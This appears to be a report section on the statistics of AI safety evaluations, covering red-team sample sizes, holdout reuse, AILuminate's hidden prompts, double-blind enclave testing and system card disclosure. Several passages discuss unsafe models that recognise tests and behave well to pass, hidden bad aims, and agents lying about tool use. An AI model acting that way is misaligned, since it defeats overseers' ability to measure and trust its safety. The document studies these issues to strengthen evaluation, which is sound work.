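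Recht's evidence is more compatible with severity than the exchange might suggest. If severity depends on how often a procedure leads to false claims, 120 Kaggle competitions are one way to measure it. They suggest that a large leaderboard with hidden final data seldom misleads people much about which models are better on data from the same source. This finding does not extend to the claim that a safety failure rate is 1% rather than 2%, or to a small evaluation whose failures engineers have read. Jantzen also pointed out that benchmark data may not represent the cases in which people will use the models, and a private set drawn from the same source cannot test whether it does.

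In a comment on Mayo's account, the statistician Christian Hennig said he was more concerned about researchers who run their own benchmarks. They tune their own method until it does well, barely tune its competitors and then report a clear win. A significance test would not help, because the choices of data, metric and settings are too complex to correct for as one would for ten separate tests. Hennig thought severe testing would need neutral evaluators. Mayo asked why they had to be neutral, since competitors have every reason to point out unfair comparisons. But competitors need to see and rerun a comparison to do this, and they usually cannot when a developer evaluates unreleased versions of its own model.

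### What a clean red-team result can prove

Even without any reuse, a test can be too small to be severe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's opinion of a model. (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.) She compares an elevated harm rate p₁ with an acceptable rate p₀. After n independent prompts with no harmful replies, the odds that the rate is elevated are multiplied by

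[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n

The table gives the results when the acceptable rate is half the elevated one.

| Elevated rate | Odds fall after 520 clean prompts by a factor of | Clean prompts needed for a factor of 10 | Clean prompts needed for a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1.3 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 1.03 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

The factor a developer needs depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a release unnecessarily. If it is 100 times as bad, and the two rates seem equally likely beforehand, the developer needs a factor of 100. For a harm that occurs in 1% of cases, this takes 915 clean prompts. The largest existing benchmark that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is more than enough. For a harm that occurs in 0.01% of cases, Kaur thinks developers may need other kinds of evidence.

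Kaur uses likelihoods rather than severity, but under both approaches a clean result provides little evidence about rare harms. After 520 clean prompts, the severity of the claim "the rate is below 0.1%" is only 0.41.

She concludes that, for 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure when the elevated rate is above about 0.13%. But as she notes later, above twice that rate a single failure is also evidence of safety. At an elevated rate of 1%, for example, one would expect about five failures, so seeing only one favours the acceptable rate. For most of the range, then, both results favour safety, and the clean one favours it slightly more. Her conclusion also assumes that the tester wants to know how often the harm occurs. If the tester wants to know whether the model can produce a dangerous output at all, one reproduced failure can be enough to show that it can.

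Her formula assumes that nobody chose the model by its score. If 20 independent candidates all have the elevated rate of 1% or all have the acceptable rate of 0.5%, and a reader learns only that the best of them had a clean result, the odds that the rate is elevated fall by a factor of about 8 rather than 14.

A test that is too small can also make a new version look as safe as the old one. Kaur estimates that a comparison on 520 prompts has only a 23% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 0.5% and 1%, so a developer would usually fail to detect such a doubling after an update. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each version.

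### Fresh tests that an unsafe model can pass

Even if a developer uses new prompts, tests a single model and fixes the pass mark in advance, an unsafe model can still pass because the testers did not know how to elicit the harmful behaviour. Kaur therefore replaces the two harm rates with the probability that a testing procedure will produce harmful behaviour in an unsafe model and the probability that it will do so in an acceptable one.

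Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of 9. A standard set of prompts with harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do as much. But if the campaign succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model, a clean result is no evidence of safety. An attack's success rate therefore does not show how useful it is as a test. (These rates are illustrations, not measurements.)

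Weak elicitation (a poor attempt to bring out the behaviour) lowers the first of these chances. If hurried testers would find the problem in only 30% of unsafe models, a clean result has a severity of 0.3. Clean results from three independent campaigns of the same quality would raise it to 0.66. Sending more prompts within one campaign may add much less, because the tester bases each prompt on earlier replies and may keep missing the same thing. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial for this reason.

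Developers can test how well their elicitation works by trying it on a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous capability. If they cannot elicit the capability from that model, failing to find it in a new one is weak evidence that the new model lacks it. Kaur says that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their elicitation procedures succeed on them. Developers need to choose the control carefully, because the capability may be much easier to elicit from a model trained to display it openly than from the model under test.

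An unsafe model can also pass because it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model would fail 3% of harmful requests in deployment, but recognises half of the test prompts and always behaves well on those. Its failure rate on the test is 1.5%, so the model has about a 66% chance of failing eight or fewer of 500 prompts. The severity of the claim "the deployment failure rate is below 3%" drops from 0.96 to 0.34. If the model recognises 90% of the prompts, the severity is almost zero. These figures would be the same even if all 500 prompts were new to the developer and the model.

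Adding prompts may not make a test more severe. If an unsafe model recognises at the start that it is being tested and behaves well from then on, its 500 safe replies all follow from one decision. Kaur points out that together they can provide no more evidence than that decision does. If 60% of unsafe models would recognise the test and behave well, a clean result has a severity of at most 0.4, whether there are 500 prompts or 50,000. A positive control that does not recognise tests can hide this problem by making the procedure seem better at exposing unsafe models than it is.

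Nobody has good figures for how often unsafe models would behave this way. Until someone measures that, a severity calculated from the number of prompts is an upper limit for claims about deployment, at least where the test is no harder than real use.

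## Keeping an evaluation informative and reporting its reuse

Engineers have to read a model's failures to fix them, but they need cases that nobody has read to find out whether the fix worked, so the same prompts cannot serve both purposes for long. A developer can divide its test cases before anyone uses them and report afterwards how it used each part.

### Training, choosing and reserved cases

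Developers can split evaluation scenarios the usual way, into training, validation and test sets. They can use the training set however they like, including for fine-tuning. They use the validation set to compare candidates, study failures and adjust thresholds, but do not train on it. They hold out the test set until they have settled on the exact system they want to release, and the failure rate in the system card should come only from that set.

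Suppose a developer has 3,000 harmful requests outside its training data. It uses 2,000 to choose between candidates and reserves the other 1,000. It picks the candidate with the lowest failure rate on the 2,000 and tests only that one on the reserved requests, so selection bias affects the first score but not the second.

If the selected model has no failures on the 1,000 reserved cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on its failure rate. The developer can claim only this bound, not 0.1%, even if the model has no failures on all 3,000 cases, because the other 2,000 helped to select or shape it.

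The way the developer splits the cases also affects how informative the reserved set is. Suppose the 3,000 cases are 300 requests, each worded ten ways. If the developer assigns every wording at random, about 98% of the requests will have wordings in both sets, and engineers will have seen nearly everything in the reserved set in another form. Keeping all ten wordings of a request in the same set avoids this. The reserved set then contains 100 requests, and if the model treats all ten wordings alike, a clean result gives an upper bound of about 3%, not the 0.3% that 1,000 independent cases would give.

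The developer can also reserve whole types of scenario to test whether good behaviour carries over to cases unlike those that guided training. If 200 of the reserved cases use disguises that appear in neither of the other sets, and the model fails none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate for such disguises would be 1.5%.

### Writing the plan before opening the set

The developer should write down the pass mark before anyone opens the reserved set. Requiring zero failures is simple but harsh, because a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has only a 37% chance of passing a 1,000-case test. A developer that wants to show a failure rate below 1% can allow up to four failures in those 1,000 cases. A model with a true rate of 1% would then pass 2.9% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 0.3% would pass about 82% of the time.

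The plan should also settle other choices that the result might influence:

- the system under test, including its system prompt and any classifiers that screen its replies
- the grader, and the rule for excluding ambiguous cases
- the number of attempts, and what happens after a failed one

The team should look for mistakes in the grader and the test software while it is still using the choosing set. If it finds a bug during the reserved test, somebody will probably have to read reserved cases to fix it.

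### When the reserved set fails

Suppose the model fails nine of the 1,000 reserved cases. The developer's plan doesn't allow it to release the model, but its engineers should still read the nine replies, because some may be serious and real users could run into the same fault. Once the engineers have read them and changed the model, the 1,000 cases join the choosing set, and the revised model needs a new reserved set. The 0.9% failure rate is still a fair estimate, but only for the original model.

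The developer could keep the set informative for longer by telling engineers only whether the model passed or failed. That reveals little about individual cases, so the engineers would have to find the fault using other data. This may be reasonable if the failures are mild and the choosing set contains plenty like them, but it is hard to defend if the model has explained how to make a weapon.

Cases can safely move from the reserved set to the choosing set and then to the training set, but never back. *Data Split Strategies for Evolving Predictive Models* proposes several workflows for deciding which set newly collected data should join. Retired cases are still useful for checking that an update has not brought back an old fault. For medical software, *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026) proposes a similar measure called retention, a model's performance on earlier datasets. Low retention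 may be a concern if those datasets still represent some current patients.

A developer that writes a new reserved set each time a model fails the evaluation still has to count its attempts. If the limit is four failures in 1,000 and every model tested has a true failure rate of 1%, there is about a 14% chance that at least one will pass within five attempts. Lowering the limit to three failures keeps that chance just under 5%.

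### AILuminate's hidden prompts

AILuminate is a safety benchmark for chatbots from MLCommons. Its suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as it needed, and MLCommons split them into a public practice test and a hidden official test, according to its *Robust Assessment Standard*. Each test has 12,000 prompts per language, covering 12 categories of hazard.

| | Practice test | Official test |
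|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Available to developers | Hidden |
| What the developer learns | How the grader classified each reply | A report of grades |
| Purpose | Repeated testing during development | The final result |
| Publishing the result | Forbidden | Allowed |

The practice test is a choosing set. MLCommons' *Technical Users* invites developers to keep using it until their model is ready. But MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* asks them not to train on the practice prompts, because a model trained on them could do well on the practice test without doing as well on the official one.

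Other rules limit what a developer can claim. A system counts as a different system under the benchmark after any change, even to its system prompt or the randomness of its replies, so a developer cannot retune a model and keep the grade. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* also forbid comparing official results across versions or languages. When MLCommons announced its policy on which systems to test, it said it had tried to balance giving developers notice and a practice test against keeping the results up to date.

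Because the practice and official prompts come from the same pool, a much worse official result would suggest that a developer had overfitted to the practice prompts. With 12,000 independent prompts in each test and a failure rate of 2%, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is 0.18 percentage points. MLCommons could detect overfitting that a developer with a few hundred prompts would miss.

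The grades are less precise than they look. The highest, Excellent, requires fewer than 0.1% of replies to violate the standard, or at most 11 in 12,000. With 11 violations, the 95% upper bound on the true violation rate is 0.15%. A model would need six or fewer to show with 95% confidence that its true rate is below 0.1%. The other grades depend on how a system compares with a reference system built from the safest small open models, so they could change when the reference does.

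Repeated official tests would also leak information, although the developer never sees a failed prompt. Each report gives one of five grades overall and in each of the 12 categories, so up to 1.2 billion different reports are possible. A developer that kept taking the official test and working on its weakest category would be reusing the test adaptively.

MLCommons' documents are also inconsistent about whether some of the hidden prompts are public. *Technical Users* describes the public demonstration set as a sample of the official test, while the announcement of the set's release calls it a sample of the practice test. The second description is more plausible, since the official prompts are supposed to be secret.

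### Outside evaluators who keep their prompts secret

An outside evaluator usually has to send its prompts to a model on the developer's servers, where the developer could read or store them. Contracts and promises not to keep logs reduce this risk, but the evaluator still has to trust the developer. The developer could instead give the evaluator a copy of the model, but few companies will do this.

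*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026, in which neither side had to reveal its material. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the evaluators were AVERI, a research institute that specialises in auditing AI, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

The method relies on a secure enclave, a computer whose processor encrypts everything it holds in memory, so that even the cloud company running it cannot read the contents. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

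1. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and both sides check it.
2. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its prompts, both encrypted.
3. Each side approves the code that will run.
4. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the two sides have agreed should get them.

AVERI used AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed, and its own staff graded the replies. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the replies. (OpenMined is the non-profit that wrote the software.)

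The protection was incomplete. Some of Google's software was proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all the code that handled its prompts, and both sides relied on Google's own services to verify what the enclave was running. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and say that legal agreements and code review now slow such tests more than computing does. Their paper is about how to run the test and gives no failure rate for the model.

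With stronger guarantees, an evaluator could use the same prompts on several models without any developer seeing them. This would prevent leakage but not adaptive reuse, because a developer could still change its model in response to the score and have it tested again on the same prompts. The US government is also interested in the approach, and NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research between NIST's AI testing centre and OpenMined.

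### Medical software that keeps changing

Regulators of medical devices face the same problem when a manufacturer updates an algorithm that reads scans or predicts illness. Labelled patient data are expensive, so manufacturers want to test each update on the data they already have. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* warns that this reuse can give misleadingly good results.

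Gossmann and colleagues (2021) repeatedly retrained five kinds of algorithm and tested them on the same small dataset. The measured performance rose well above the true performance. Thresholdout, the reusable-holdout method, reduced this bias but made the estimates less certain.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for smaller datasets. Several of the researchers work at the FDA, though the paper does not represent its official views. As in Nakkiran and Błasiok's generic holdout, the manufacturer learns only whether each update passes. But development continues after a pass, so the number of possible updates doubles at each step. With 15 updates there are 2^15 − 1, or 32,767, possible tests. Dividing a 10% chance of error equally among them leaves about 0.0003% for each, which makes even good updates hard to approve.

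Feng and colleagues make this correction less strict in three ways. First, when an update passes, they reassign its share of the permitted error to later tests. Second, they account for the similarity between versions. Third, they let the manufacturer describe in advance exactly how it would update the model if it ignored the test results. The closer the actual updates are to this plan, the smaller the correction.

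In the first simulation, a manufacturer tried to overfit. The original model was already the best possible, so all 50 updates the manufacturer proposed were worse. Testing every update at the 10% significance level on the same 100 cases led to at least one bad approval 75% of the time. On average, the approved models appeared to have improved but had become worse. All the corrected procedures kept the chance of a bad approval to about 10%.

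In a second simulation, the manufacturer could submit up to 15 updates, most of them real improvements. The equal-shares method approved an average of two, and the method with an advance plan approved an average of 5.5. The methods ranked in the same order on hospital data for predicting dangerously low blood pressure.

A safety team could adopt the error budget and the advance plan, but the guarantee holds only while engineers see nothing except pass or fail, so they need new data once they read a failed case.

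The FDA also lets manufacturers have updates authorised in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the process, and *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) dates the final version to August 2025. A manufacturer specifies the changes it expects to make and how it will validate them (Mondaq, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but must follow the plan exactly.

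This is similar to preregistering a pass mark, except that an outside body approves it. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the guidance also says developers must never show test data to the algorithm during training. That rule does not by itself settle how often a manufacturer can reuse the same test data for later updates. The FDA's research page says better methods for this are still needed.

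Changes to language models are harder to specify in advance than changes to a scan reader, because developers often do not know which training method they will use next. They can still decide in advance which test to use and what happens if a model fails it.

Old data can sometimes legitimately reduce the cost of a new test. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes reusing results from an earlier clinical trial for patients on whom the old and new models agree. In three case studies, successive versions agreed 46% to 65% of the time. The method can fail if the patients or their risks have changed since the earlier trial. It is also harder to apply to language models, because an update can change the reply to almost every prompt.

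### Checking against real use

A reserved set estimates the true failure rate, which can differ from the deployment failure rate. The most direct way to check the deployment failure rate is to predict it and compare the prediction with later deployment data. Outside evaluators can rarely do this because they have no access to private conversations.

OpenAI tested whether public conversations could take their place (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*). The researchers randomly chose about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of one million that users agreed to share between April 2023 and May 2024. They had five recent OpenAI models write a new final reply to each conversation, and a grading model checked the replies for 19 kinds of failure. They then compared the failure rates with estimates from roughly 200,000 or more real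 ChatGPT conversations per model.

The predictions were off by an average factor of 3.6, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11. If the failure rate in WildChat is 1 in 10,000, the production rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 900 to 1 in 110,000. An ordinary 95% confidence interval would be much narrower, about 5 to 18 per 100,000 for ten failures in 100,000 conversations, because it allows only for chance and not for differences between old public conversations and current private ones.

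Even so, this is useful information about failures whose rates span four orders of magnitude. The errors were only 1.86 times as large as those of predictions based on OpenAI's own recent data. Hiding the models' reasoning from the grader, as an outside evaluator would usually have to, raised the average error only from 3.6 to 4.0.

Predictions based on WildChat were much less accurate for failures connected with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about using a tool or finishing work. Errors for these six categories were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they contain little of the work that people now give to AI agents. The production data also provide little evidence about agents, because they came from ChatGPT rather than Codex, OpenAI's coding product.

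The comparison would also miss any failure that the grader consistently overlooks, because Sheahan and Carroll used the same kind of automated grading for both sets of conversations. Because WildChat is public, developers could start choosing models by their WildChat scores. Those scores would then become less reliable as predictions, so someone would have to repeat the comparison with production data.

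### What system cards disclose

To interpret a score in a system card, a reader needs to know how many versions of the model the developer tested, which evaluations it used to guide training and which it held out. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives some of this information. It says Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many snapshots of a model during training and used the results to guide that training.

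After publication, members of the team said that they had not held out any evaluation until the end, but had relied less on evaluations that had contributed a lot to training. They also said that they had not tuned the model very hard to do well on the alignment assessment, and that the assessment was not meant to prove the model safe.

Testing many snapshots also had a benefit. The team argued that a model with hidden bad aims would probably have shown signs of them at some stage of training, even if the final version showed none. The history of a model's scores can therefore provide evidence that the final scores don't, but only to readers who can see it.

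Kutasov and colleagues gave the most useful kind of detail by naming the production models trained on data resembling the blackmail scenarios, so readers know which perfect scores to discount.

### A disclosure list

The table shows what a developer could disclose, with entries for a fictional model.

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| System tested | Final weights, system prompt and reply classifier, all unchanged since the test |
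| Claim and pass mark | True failure rate on harmful requests below 1%. At most three failures in 1,000, with up to five attempts on new reserved sets. Recorded before the first attempt |
| Candidates | 20 checkpoints compared by safety score. Another 60 dropped earlier because they ran too slowly |
| Uses of the results | 31 runs on 2,000 choosing cases. Engineers read the failures and wrote training examples in response |
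| Reserved cases | 1,000 in each set, split by request. Access logs show no earlier use. Outside graders, no exclusions |
| Every reserved result | First attempt: nine failures, after which engineers revised the model. Second attempt: two failures |
| Reported score | 0.2%, with an upper bound of 0.84% after allowing for five attempts |
| Not tested | Long conversations, use of tools, and the failure rate in deployment |

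The number of permitted attempts changes the upper bound. A reader who saw only the second result, two failures in 1,000, would calculate a 95% upper bound of 0.63%. With up to five attempts, the developer needs a 99% bound for each one to keep the overall confidence at 95%, and for this result that bound is 0.84%. The model still passes, but by a smaller margin.

None of these entries requires developers to publish prompts. Some developers will not know how often engineers ran an evaluation or who read the failures. They should say so, and readers should then treat the evaluation as part of the choosing set.

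### What this costs

Keeping an evaluation secret makes its mistakes harder to find. Outsiders cannot check whether AILuminate's hidden prompts are realistic, and MLCommons does not release its grading model. If that model fails to detect a certain kind of harm, every system's grade could be too high without outsiders noticing. Publishing reserved cases after retiring them would let outsiders look for such mistakes, but only after developers had relied on the results.

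Holding cases back also leaves engineers fewer cases in which to find faults. Suppose a fault appears in one in 3,000 requests and the evaluation has 3,000 cases. If engineers can read the results for all of them, they have a 37% chance of never seeing the fault. If they can read only 2,000, the chance rises to 51%. For common faults the loss is negligible, because the cases they can read will include many examples. For rare and serious faults, it may be better to let engineers see everything and to collect new cases before making a claim.

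A hidden test can also reveal a fault without helping anyone fix it. A developer whose model gets a poor AILuminate grade for one hazard has to look for the cause using the practice prompts. This usually works if the practice prompts also expose the fault, but not if only the hidden prompts do.

New evaluations are expensive, and they make progress harder to track. As with the rebuilt ImageNet test, a worse result on a new set may only mean that the new cases are harder. Running both sets on an older model that nobody tuned on either can help show whether they are. But with 1,000 cases in each set and a failure rate of about 2%, the standard error of the difference is 0.6 percentage points, so a real difference of one point could easily go undetected.

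Writing all the prompts at once and splitting them at random into several sets, as MLCommons did, keeps the sets comparable, but they all go out of date together. WildChat's conversations from 2023 and 2024 still predicted many ordinary chat failures in 2026 but predicted failures involving tools poorly, so reserved prompts may stay useful much longer for some risks than for others.

Developers have most reason to reserve test cases when a release decision depends on a particular failure rate. If a developer has only 50 good test cases for an unfamiliar risk and reserves 20 of them, finding no failures in those 20 would give an upper bound of about 14% on the failure rate. The developer would probably do better to use all 50 to find and fix faults, and not report a failure rate.
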